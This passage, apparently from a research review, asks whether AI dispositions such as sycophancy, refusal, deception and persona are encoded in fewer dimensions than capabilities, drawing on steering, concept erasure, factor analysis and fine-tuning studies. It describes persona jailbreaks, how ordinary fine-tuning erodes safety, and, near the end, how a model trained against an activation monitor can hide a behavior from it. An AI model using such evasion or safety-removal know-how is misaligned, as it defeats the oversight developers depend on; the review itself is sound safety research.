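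The steering results leave a similar doubt, because a single direction for agreement in general would also have produced them. Steering Qwen3-30B toward sycophantic agreement changed that behavior by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and the other behaviors by at most about 1 point. But the model already agreed with every correct claim, so genuine agreement couldn't rise. When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered against genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement was already near zero and could hardly fall.

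Their test on harder questions avoids this problem, because the model agreed with misinformation about half the time before steering. The vector for sycophantic agreement changed that behavior 4.5 times as much as it changed any other, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9, so the two can be partly separated. The evidence that praise is a separate disposition is stronger, because steering agreement barely changed praise, and steering praise mostly had little effect on agreement.

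The choice of contrast affects what a vector captures. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a vector meant to represent sycophancy mostly captured agreement in general. Subtracting it also reduced agreement with hard facts, by 30% with neutral phrasing but only 3% with casual phrasing. When people rated chatbots for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), their answers separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, with an overall tendency common to all three. These ratings show how sycophancy looks to users, and they are compatible with one internal direction or many.

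### Removing bias from activations

Another way to count dimensions is to remove directions until a probe can no longer detect the property. Researchers developed this approach to reduce social bias. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues used pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a gender direction in word embeddings, which represent each word as one fixed vector. They then removed that direction from words that should be neutral, such as occupations. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg showed that much of the bias survived. Stereotypically female words still clustered together, and a classifier could still predict whether a word had originally been biased male or female.

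Iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, repeats the removal. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes training a linear classifier to predict gender, removing the direction it uses, and training another on what is left. This can continue until a new classifier does no better than chance. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) argues that models that combine images and text need several rounds because they encode sensitive attributes along several correlated directions.

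A later method, *LEACE* (2023), removes all linear information in one step, and the mathematics behind it limits how many dimensions this can take. Suppose an attribute has *k* classes, such as *k* ethnic groups, and the activations in class *i* have mean μᵢ. Making these means equal is enough to prevent any linear predictor from using the activations to predict the attribute. A linear predictor computes scores w·h + b from an activation h, and training minimizes a convex loss, such as logistic loss. Because the loss is convex, its average over a class is at least as large as its value at the class's mean activation. So if all the classes have the same mean μ, the predictor can't beat one that always outputs w·μ + b.

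The means are equal when the differences

μ₂ − μ₁, μ₃ − μ₁, …, μ_k − μ₁

are all zero. There are k − 1 of these vectors, so they span at most k − 1 dimensions, and projecting out that span makes them all vanish. LEACE chooses the projection that changes the activations least, which usually isn't the perpendicular one.

Removing one dimension is therefore enough to erase any attribute with two classes, such as gender labeled as male or female, honest and dishonest answers, or right and wrong answers in algebra. Erasing a disposition by removing a single direction therefore doesn't show that dispositions differ from capabilities.

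Information can survive erasure in nonlinear form. Suppose that along one direction, all activations in class A are at 0, while three quarters of those in class B are at −1 and a quarter are at 3. Both classes have mean 0, so no linear predictor beats chance on convex loss, but squaring the coordinate separates them perfectly. Ranking examples by the unsquared coordinate also puts A above B 75% of the time, so AUROC can still reveal the class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes both points, and adds that the guarantee holds for the data used to calculate the means but not necessarily for new data. In the ten-bit parity example, erasing parity from the inputs by this method would remove no dimensions because the means are already equal, yet the inputs determine parity exactly.

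The classes can also have equal means overall but different means within subgroups. Suppose female doctors are at +1 and male doctors at −1 along some direction, while female nurses are at −1 and male nurses at +1. With equal numbers of each, the overall means for women and men are both zero, but anyone who knows the occupation can infer the gender from the sign. Equalizing the means within each of *m* subgroups can take up to m(k − 1) dimensions.

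Bias in language models depends on context. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that models that looked fair in simple hiring tests showed racial and gender bias of up to 12% when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture. Ablating a bias direction removes only the linear part of the bias. Letting gender affect a hiring decision is a disposition, but a probe for gender measures only whether the model represents gender, which it also needs to do to translate "I went" into French.

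### How many directions does deception have?

Language models seem to represent deception along many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers and trained probes to tell the arguments apart. They then removed directions iteratively until the probes did no better than chance, which took about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models.

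Yet there were only two classes, so by the argument above, removing one well-chosen direction would have been enough on the training data. Iterative removal takes more rounds because it removes each classifier's direction rather than the difference of means. If a classifier's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with that difference, removing it leaves 95% of the difference. At that rate, it takes 49 rounds to shrink the difference to a tenth of its original size. The counts of 20 to 100 could therefore come from a single difference between honest and deceptive arguments.

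Ying and colleagues used the same method but found better evidence for several dimensions. After removing the directions that worked for every kind of truth, they found others that worked for one kind and barely worked for the rest. A single difference of means can't explain directions that detect different things. Truth behaves like an attribute with subgroups, where part of the difference between true and false is common to all kinds of statement and part is specific to each.

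### Skills under the same method

Probing has found clear multi-dimensional structure in skills. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with day *d* at roughly

(cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7)

and the months in another. A circle needs two dimensions, and adding three days could be a rotation by three sevenths of a turn. The study reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic.

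In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later found a different mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model first computed 6 + 8 = 14 and then converted 14 to February. They tested this by copying part of the activation from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, which made the model answer "February". A probe could easily decode the circle of months from the word "August", but the circle was missing at the point where the model did the addition, so that step didn't use the structure the probe had found.

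Feucht and colleagues also measured how large a subspace they had to copy to change the answer. Eight dimensions worked best for months and weekdays, and 16 for hours and ordinary addition. These were the largest sizes they tried, so the best size could be larger, and smaller ones may work nearly as well. The model represents the sum by its position in cycles of length 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each cycle takes two coordinates, except the cycle of length 2, which takes only one for whole numbers, so all six take 11.

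Other skills involve curved structures too. To decide where to break a line, a model has to track how many characters it has written. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that the count lies along a curve that many attention heads build together. This one quantity takes up several dimensions because the curve's bending helps keep different counts distinguishable. But a curve through the data doesn't always represent a continuous quantity. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations steadily around the weekday circle and found that the model's behavior changed in steps, as though the circle held seven separate states.

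Much of the reason these structures look more complex than a single direction for refusal or truth is how the data are labeled. Researchers usually label a disposition as present or absent, and the means of two groups can differ along at most one dimension. A weekday has seven possible values, which allows up to six dimensions, and a sum can have hundreds of values. Things that aren't dispositions also look one-dimensional when they are given a two-way label. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) found that one direction distinguishes literal from figurative uses of a noun with an AUROC of about 0.9, and that adding dimensions made the result worse. Miao and Ungar similarly found a direction for a capability, whether a model will answer a question correctly.

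Finer labels also narrow the gap between dispositions and capabilities. *Beyond Language* (2026) found that the part of a concept's representation that stays the same across formats levels off at about 8 to 10 dimensions. That is close to the 8 to 15 components that Yoo and Skapars needed for deception, though the two numbers measure different things. Nobody appears to have made a fair comparison, which would require labeling lies by kind, subject and motive as finely as Feucht and colleagues labeled sums, then finding the smallest subspace that can be copied from one prompt to another to change which lie the model tells.

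## Counting factors: characters within a model and differences between models

A researcher who labels answers as honest or dishonest limits in advance how many dimensions a probe can find. Researchers can avoid this limit by collecting many measurements and finding the smallest number of underlying scores that would reproduce most of the variation in them. Some have done this for the characters a single model can play, and others for the differences between models.

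### Components and chance

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of data varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies most after that, and so on. If the data are scores on *p* tests, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, the variances along the components add up to *p*. When every pair of tests has a correlation of *r*, the largest component has a variance of

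1 + (p − 1)r

For example, 12 tests with correlations of 0.8 give a first component of 9.8, or 82% of the total.

Even unrelated tests correlate a little by chance, so the first component's variance is always above 1. Parallel analysis allows for this by running the same calculation on many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table. It keeps a component only if its variance is above the 95th percentile for components of the same rank in the random tables. Factor analysis is a related method that models only the variation the tests have in common, so its percentages are shares of a smaller total.

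### The space of characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including consultant, jester, ghost and hive. Each model answered the same 240 questions under five instructions for each role, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers that weren't in character and averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector. They averaged separately for answers where the model played the role fully and answers where it remained an AI with some of the role's attributes, so one role could yield two vectors. Each model had between 377 and 463 vectors in total.

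Four components explained 70% of the variance among these vectors in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These are small numbers for activations with thousands of dimensions, but they depend on the 70% cutoff. If the remaining 30% of Gemma's variance were split equally among the other 444 components, reaching 90% would take 300 components.

If playing a ghost changes answers about death in one way and answers about cooking in another, averaging also removes most of that difference. The analysis therefore counts the dimensions of each role's typical effect, which could be far fewer than the model needs to play the role.

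The first component was much the same in all three models. It had roles such as bard and ghost at one end and evaluator and consultant at the other, and the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The later components were less similar. On the second, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. On the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's was almost unrelated to theirs. So models seem to share one main axis of character, while the other axes depend partly on the model.

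Lu and colleagues also found that this persona space accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations across 18,777 chat responses. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the text. That fits the hypothesis, since content includes the knowledge and skill a response draws on. But the share of variance doesn't measure the number of dimensions, and a low-variance direction can still matter a great deal, as the refusal direction in OLMo-3 does.

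To find out whether post-training creates these axes, the researchers ran the chat version of Gemma's answers through the base version. The base version's first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat version's. This is limited evidence that the axes exist before post-training, because both versions processed the same text, and answers written as a ghost differ from answers written as a consultant whichever model processes them. In a better test, the researchers steered two base models toward the Assistant end of the axis and had them continue "My job is to". The models then described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant more often, and a religious purpose less often.

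These results don't show that characters have fewer dimensions than skills, because nobody appears to have run the same analysis on skills. One could give a model 275 tasks, such as translating a passage, counting its verbs or finding a flaw in its argument, and apply every task to the same 240 passages. Averaging the activations for each task would give 275 task vectors to compare with the role vectors. If each task had its own passages, differences in topic would add dimensions. The role analysis avoided this by asking every role the same questions. If the tasks also took 4 to 19 components, characters would be no simpler than skills in this sense.

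### The Assistant Axis and activation capping

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the model's mean activation when it acts as its usual self, minus the mean of the vectors for roles it plays fully. At the middle layer, this axis had a cosine above 0.71 with the first component, so at least half of its squared length lies along that component.

Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When asked to act as an economist, Qwen normally still said it was a language model, but with moderate steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, the models' responses often became mystical or theatrical. Steering toward the Assistant made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona, which otherwise succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

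Models also moved along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations about coding and writing they stayed close to the Assistant, but they drifted away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The farther a model had drifted in one turn, the more often it complied with a harmful request in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. These correlations leave at least 73% of the variance in compliance unexplained. One reason is that the "demon" character complied more often than the "angel", though both are about equally far from the Assistant. A model's distance from its default character is therefore only one of the dimensions that matter for its conduct.

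To keep models from drifting, the researchers used activation capping, which changes an activation only when its component along the axis *v* falls below a threshold τ:

h' = h − min(v·h − τ, 0) v

If τ is 5, an activation with a component of 8 stays as it is, and one with a component of 3 has 2*v* added, which raises the component to 5. Ordinary steering would shift both by the same amount.

Capping reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold that gave the best results on these tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts. They also had to cap 8 layers at once in Qwen and 16 in Llama to get a useful effect. Each layer has its own version of the axis, so the intervention uses 8 or 16 directions.

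### Competence and warmth

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) found even fewer main axes when they studied traits. They used 385 scales between opposite traits, such as cold to warm and ignorant to knowledgeable. For each scale, they had Qwen 2.5-7B describe how characters at either end would behave in the same situations, then took the difference between the mean activations for the two ends as the scale's vector. The first component of these vectors explained 37% of the variance and mostly concerned competence. The second explained 22% and concerned warmth, and the third explained less than 10%.

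Psychologists had found the same two dimensions in people's impressions of one another by 1968. Geng and colleagues also compared the vectors with about 77 million volunteer ratings of fictional characters. The relationships among traits in the model correlated at 0.77 with those in the ratings, and at 0.71 after the researchers removed comparisons between near-synonyms. This supports the assumption in Africa and Irving's proposal that models learn how traits go together from text by and about people.

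Some of the match may come from what the model knew about particular characters, because the prompts named them. On the 220 scales testable with and without names, leaving out the names lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.64. The study also covered only one model. It did no steering, so the two axes describe how the model represents traits but may not determine how it behaves.

The percentages also depend on the list of traits. Adding twenty more synonyms for "friendly" would raise the warmth component's share without changing anything in the model. The largest axis of personality was how capable a character seems, which a model can represent with one direction, though being capable may take many directions.

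### Capabilities across models

In comparisons between models, by contrast, capabilities look almost one-dimensional. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks. Even for pairs from different categories, the median was 0.68.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 configurations of recent models, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding, long documents and paid work. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Parallel analysis supported keeping only this component, whose variance was 9.53 against a threshold of 1.79. The second component's variance was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among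 156 models on ten benchmarks, which they took partly as a sign that the benchmarks are redundant.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a first component that explains about half of the variance and a second that was borderline by parallel analysis. Models that scored high on the second component were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models.

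However, parallel analysis can miss a real second factor when the first is very large, so retaining only one factor is a weaker result than it sounds. The variances of Zhu's 12 components add up to 12, and the first component left only 2.47 for the other eleven. The second would have needed 64% of that to reach the threshold of 1.57.

Zhu found signs of this when using the other benchmarks to predict each of the four that stand in for paid work. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better only with linear prediction methods, which were also the most accurate. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, retained five factors for 19 reasoning tasks, although one dominated. According to Zhu, earlier studies had retained between one and eight factors, and the number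 depended on the rule for choosing how many to keep as well as on the data.

### Behavior across models

In most studies, models differ in behavior along more dimensions than that. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* found six behavioral factors in 27,803 records of 80 models working as agents. From 318 candidate features, the researchers kept 79 that were stable for each model, held across tasks and distinguished models from one another. They analyzed the 31 action features separately from the 48 language features. The action features gave two factors, how often a model states a plan and how much it analyzes before acting, and the language features gave the other four.

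The researchers never combined the two sets, so an action factor and a language factor couldn't merge even if they were closely related. Fewer than six factors might therefore be enough. The factors also describe working style more than alignment. "Talkative", for instance, measures whether a model writes in full sentences, and "responsible" mostly measures words such as "we" and "please". None of the six measures honesty or refusal.

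Safety studies come closer to measuring those dispositions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while three explained 77%. The main factor was strictness, with refusal of harmful requests at one end and a test of over-refusal at the other. This pattern would be expected if developers partly set a single threshold for refusal, because a stricter model would refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. A second factor, which included a test of common misconceptions, was almost unrelated to strictness.

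Even a single benchmark of harmful requests can need several dimensions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) chose three for HarmBench, one each for standard requests, requests with added context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Statistical models with two to seven dimensions predicted the answers about equally well, so the evidence against one dimension is stronger than the evidence for exactly three.

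Two other studies complicate this pattern. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined agent safety benchmarks together with two capability benchmarks. The first component explained 48.7% of the variance but mixed safety with capability, and parallel analysis retained no factors in a rank-based version. With only 18 models, all but the strongest factors would have been hard to detect.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) is the clearest exception. It scored 24 models on 37 alignment behaviors and found one factor that explained 60.2% of the variance, making it about as dominant as the factors found for capabilities. Across the 19 models with capability scores, this factor correlated with capability at 0.72.

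| Study | What it compared | Factors retained | Share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 12 capability benchmarks | 1 | 79% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 capability benchmarks | 1 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Capability benchmarks created since 2023 | 1, with a borderline second | About 50% |
| Kearns | 19 reasoning tasks | 5 | 72% of shared variance |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | 31 features of action | 2 | 43% |
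| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | 48 features of language | 4 | 28% |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 8 safety benchmarks | 3 | 47% |
| *Pressure Reveals Character* | 37 alignment behaviors | 1 | 60% |

Taken at face value, most of these results reverse the hypothesis. Capabilities vary across models along roughly one dimension, and dispositions along several.

### Why the reversal doesn't settle the question

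Skills could rise together across models even if they have nothing in common inside any model. Larger and newer models have more parameters, more data and better training, which improve most skills. Suppose each model's score on a test is its general level plus an independent part with a variance of 1. If the general level has a variance of 9, any two tests have a correlation of 0.9, and the first component of 12 tests explains 91% of the variance. Among models released in the same month, the general level might have a variance of only 1. The correlation would then be 0.5 and the first component would explain 54%, although nothing about the skills had changed. Epoch AI similarly warns that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations between benchmarks.

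Size and release date seem to explain part of the general factor. When Kearns removed the effect of model size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no fall. A sizable general factor remained in both studies. It could come from other common causes, such as the quality of the training data.

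Developers' aims could produce the same contrast. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation of the general factor, in which one underlying ability governs every skill, from a "contingent" one, in which skills are separate but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation. Nearly all developers want models to be better at mathematics and coding, but they can reasonably disagree about how cautious or chatty a model should be. If the contingent explanation is right, a single factor should appear wherever developers agree on what counts as better, including among dispositions. That may be why the 37 alignment behaviors gave one factor and style gave several.

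The choice of tests also matters. Benchmarks tend to stay in use if they separate strong models from weak ones, which favors tests that track general capability. The study of agents selected features that differed consistently between models, whether or not those differences related to quality.

The number of factors that describe how models differ need not equal the number of directions a single model uses. Arithmetic and chemistry could each depend on 100 separate directions within a model and still form one factor across models, if every developer improves both together.

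Refusal seems to show the opposite pattern. Arditi and colleagues could control it with one direction in each of 13 models, yet models differ along several dimensions in what they refuse. These findings are compatible if every model expresses refusal along one direction, but training has made each model sensitive to different degrees to copyright, context and other features of a request.

Factor analysis of many versions of one model avoids some of these problems, because all the versions have the same size and pretraining. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured 19 traits in 73 to 89 versions of each of three models, made with prompts, SFT and RL. Parallel analysis supported three factors for Qwen3.5-9B and its base model, and four for Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Three of the factors were similar in all three models. When the researchers used only the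 14 to 18 versions that SFT had pushed toward a trait, the analysis supported one or two factors, so the count depends on the number of versions and how they were made. Measuring 19 skills in the same versions would show whether skills take more factors than traits when size and pretraining are the same.

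## What this implies for the robustness of alignment

If a small change to a model can install a behavior, an equally small change may remove it. This is well established for the deliberate removal of refusal, since a small edit to the weights has the same effect as ablating the refusal direction. Accidental loss is harder to explain. Fine-tuning a model on arithmetic isn't meant to change what it refuses, and among billions of weights, an update made for one purpose should almost never point along the few directions that matter for another.

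### How harmless training could damage safety

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose a reason why harmless fine-tuning often damages safety anyway. They score a model by the log-probability it gives to ideal answers, and they assume that the aligned model starts out perfect by this standard. A small change Δθ to its weights then costs approximately

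½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where *F*, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sharply the model's answers change along each direction in weight space. Moving a distance *c* along an eigenvector of *F* with eigenvalue λ costs ½λc², so λ measures how steep the loss of safety is in that direction.

The argument requires that only a few directions are steep, that fine-tuning starts out almost perpendicular to them, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path toward them.

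A model with two weights shows how this could happen. Suppose *x* matters for the new task, *y* matters for safety, both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −x − kxy. At first, gradient descent changes only *x*. But once *x* has grown, raising *y* also lowers the loss, so *y* starts to move. After a short training time *t*, *x* is about *t* and *y* is about ½kt². The cost to safety is

½λy² = λk²t⁴/8

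so training for twice as long does 16 times the damage. If training had pushed *y* directly from the start, *y* would have grown in proportion to *t*, and doubling the time would only have quadrupled the damage. Springer and colleagues prove that this fourth-power growth occurs early in training whenever their conditions hold, and they suggest that it explains why safety can seem to collapse suddenly.

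Their evidence that the conditions hold is limited. They didn't measure how strongly the curvature bends the path because they thought it would take too much computation. A direct test may be feasible, though, since the theorem uses only the product of the curvature matrix with one vector, which takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient. For the first condition, they estimated *F* from 100 safe answers, with one gradient per answer, and found a few large eigenvalues. But a matrix estimated this way has rank at most 100 for any behavior. The estimate also used only safe answers, so it can't show that safety has fewer steep directions than mathematics.

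They then fine-tuned two small models on several datasets. Another model scored the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
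| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Training Qwen on 100 ordinary mathematics problems caused most of the increase in harmfulness that training it on openly harmful answers did. In Llama, an adapter trained on the same problems caused no increase, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Harmless training can therefore do serious damage, but the amount depends heavily on the model.

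With full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA, the datasets that made the models most harmful mostly also produced weight changes with a high ΔθᵀFΔθ. This value grows with the square of the size of the change, so it may partly reflect how far each dataset moved the weights. Because it describes finished models, it can't distinguish a path that bent toward the steep directions from one that headed there from the start. Ponkshe and colleagues' results count somewhat against bending, since their finished updates lay no more along the alignment directions than along random ones. However, they defined those directions by the size of the alignment update, not by steepness.

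### Reverting to earlier behavior

A second explanation concerns what a model says rather than the geometry of its weights. In 2025, Ji and colleagues described a "rebound effect", the tendency of fine-tuned models to revert toward their pretrained behavior when someone trains them further. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for how each step of SFT changes *S*, the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. The change has two parts. One depends on whether the training data look more like the model's aligned answers or its unaligned ones. The other doesn't depend on the data, and in the simplest version of the theory it is proportional to

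−S·A + (1 − S)·B

*A* is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens in aligned answers, and *B* is the same sum for unaligned answers. Each is 1 if the model always continues the same way and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely continuations. If *S* is 0.9 and *A* and *B* are both 0.1, the expression is −0.08. If the model instead words every refusal identically, *A* is 1 and the expression is −0.89, so the pull away from alignment is about 11 times as strong. When *S* is low, the expression can become positive, which makes misaligned models unstable too.

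When *A* and *B* are equal, however, the formula pulls *S* toward one half, not toward its pretrained value. So the formula helps explain why a strongly trained disposition is unstable, but not why it would return to where it started.

Huang and colleagues took pretrained Llama and Gemma models and trained them first on safe answers, then on unsafe ones. The models' safety quickly fell to its starting level, no matter how long they had trained on safe answers. Misaligned models likewise lost most of their misalignment within a few steps of training on good answers. Neither result is surprising, since the second stage taught the opposite behavior.

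In a more informative experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the unsafe answers with general instructions unrelated to safety. Models that had learned safety from narrow data, such as a fixed refusal template, lost it faster than models that had learned from varied data, even when compared at the same level of safety. But every model had also been trained on that instruction dataset before the safety training, so some of the loss may come from relearning something familiar.

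In their third experiment, Huang and colleagues trained models on a behavior, reversed it until the scores were back near the baseline, and then trained on the original data again. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models relearned the behavior. This held for safety, emergent misalignment and whether a model wrote positive or negative text. Lost safety may therefore take little training to restore, but a model that developers have trained out of misalignment may also become misaligned again more easily than its behavior suggests. Huang and colleagues recommend training on diverse data and not relying on behavior alone to audit a model.

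None of this requires dispositions to be low-dimensional, and Huang and colleagues leave open the connection to single directions. Later training also degrades skills, as the projection experiments below show, so reversion isn't good evidence that dispositions differ from capabilities.

Large production models seem more stable than these experiments suggest. Google DeepMind took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only SFT, and compared them with the released models, which had also gone through later stages such as RL. The SFT-only and released models scored similarly on unsafe answers, over-refusal, ethical dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. Most of their safety-relevant behavior therefore seems to have been in place after SFT and changed little in later training, though that training may have included data that helped maintain it. The researchers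 caution against assuming the same of other model families.

### Why few dimensions don't make a trait fragile

The cost formula shows that fragility depends on how steep the loss is and how far later training moves the weights along the steep directions. The number of directions matters much less. For a random update of length η in a model with *n* weights, Springer and colleagues show that the expected cost is

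(η² / 2n) × (sum of the eigenvalues of F)

Suppose one trait depends on a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1,000, and another depends on 1,000 directions with eigenvalues of 1. Random updates do the same expected damage to both, but the damage to the first is less predictable. About two thirds of updates do less than the average damage to it, while a few do several times as much. When the directions are equally steep, random updates do less damage to a trait that depends on fewer of them. If the single direction also had an eigenvalue of 1, the expected damage to the first trait would be a thousandth of that to the second.

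A trait's robustness also depends on how often training rewards changing it, because real updates aren't random. Training a customer-service model on user ratings might push it toward flattery at every step, while training it on algebra might hardly affect how much it flatters. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure such pressures by breaking down changes in how common a trait is during RL by cause. A one-dimensional trait that doesn't affect later rewards could last longer than a complex one that training keeps disturbing.

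A low-dimensional trait is easier to remove on purpose because there is less to find. Redundancy can offset this. If several mechanisms can each produce a refusal on their own, removing one changes little. Wollschläger and colleagues' results suggest that refusal has some of this redundancy.

### Keeping safety and skill updates apart

If the steep directions for a skill are few, developers could keep safety training away from them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do this with gradients. They compute the gradient of the loss on a small set of helpful answers and on a small set about truthfulness, and turn the two into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix *U*. They then remove the part of each safety gradient *g* that lies along them:

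g' = g − U(Uᵀg)

A very small step along g' leaves both reference losses unchanged. The table shows scores before safety training, after ordinary SFT on safety data, and after the same training with projection. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: before / SFT / projected | Llama-3.1-8B: before / SFT / projected |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8 / 90.5 / 87.4 | 56.6 / 97.3 / 94.8 |
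| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 / 64.2 / 57.6 | 15.8 / 50.0 / 47.0 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 64.3 / 57.3 / 63.0 | 67.3 / 57.1 / 60.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 3.3 / 0.8 / 3.6 | 1.9 / 0.7 / 2.9 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 73.5 / 72.0 / 73.2 | 71.1 / 70.0 / 70.9 |

Projection lowered safety scores by about 2 to 7 points on these two tests, but Qwen recovered most of its loss in instruction following and Llama recovered about a third. With DPO, both effects were larger. Projection lowered Llama's StrongReject score from 97.7 to 85.9 and raised its IFEval score from 41.2 to 63.8. It also lengthened an SFT run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

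The headline figures of Sun and colleagues make the method look better than these scores do because they average percentage changes over ten tests, which gives a large weight to tests with low starting scores. For Qwen with SFT, the average gain was 39.1% with projection and 33.9% without. The rise in SimpleQA from 0.8 to 3.6 points out of 100 accounts for more than all of that difference. Projection still preserved instruction following, but its overall advantage depends on how much one values each test.

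The subspace has rank two because Sun and colleagues used two reference datasets. Each dataset has one average gradient, however complicated the skill it tests, so the result doesn't mean that general capability has two dimensions. The subspace also becomes outdated during training. Qwen's SimpleQA score after DPO was 3.4 when they recomputed the subspace every five steps, but 1.5, about the same as without any protection, when they computed it only once. This fits Springer and colleagues' warning that the important directions shift as the weights change.

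Limiting the rank of safety training is another way to protect skills, and rank-one training left reasoning mostly intact in the models described earlier. But low rank evidently doesn't protect every skill. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, SFT with LoRA lowered IFEval scores to about 51 in both models, further than full fine-tuning did.

These methods protect skills during safety training, but a robustly aligned model must stay safe when it is later trained on new skills. The same projection could be used to protect safety instead, though the evidence for that is less encouraging. When Ponkshe and colleagues filtered the alignment directions out of a mixed update, harmfulness fell, but so did mathematics scores. Projection also helps only if whoever fine-tunes the model uses it.

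### Monitoring a direction and training against it

Monitoring a disposition takes little compute once its direction is known. Reading one direction in Gemma 2-2B takes 2,304 multiplications per token, compared with billions for running the model. Activation capping uses such a reading to decide when to intervene. Africa and Irving, writing for Resolution, hope that low-dimensional structure would also mean that alignment needs less training data, and that the data can be less accurate, so that developers could put more effort into each example.

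Using the measurement as a training target is dangerous because the model can learn to lower the measurement without changing the behavior. Suppose a behavior depends on an activation's component along a unit vector *u*, while a monitor measures the component along a unit vector *w* that has a cosine of 0.6 with *u*. Then u = 0.6w + 0.8q, where *q* is a unit vector perpendicular to *w*. The shortest activation with a component of 5 along *u* is 5u, for which the monitor reads 3. If training penalizes that reading, the model can produce 6.25q instead. The component along *u* is still 5, so the behavior hasn't changed, but the monitor now reads zero. The penalty is sure to work only if the monitored directions include everything the behavior depends on. As earlier sections described, the best directions for detecting a trait often differ from the ones that control it.

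This is a small version of Africa and Irving's worry that training against bad behavior on a thousand known dimensions would move it into others, since a model with trillions of weights has plenty of room for it. They recommend "gentle measurement", which keeps training pressure off the signals people use to see what a model is doing. In one of their examples, training a model to ignore cues that invite sycophancy can make its written reasoning a less faithful account of how it reached its answer. They report that training on overall statistics did less harm than requiring every response to match.

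A developer can put more or less optimization pressure on a measurement. Using a monitor only to pick the best of eight finished models applies 3 bits of selection, far less than thousands of training steps could.

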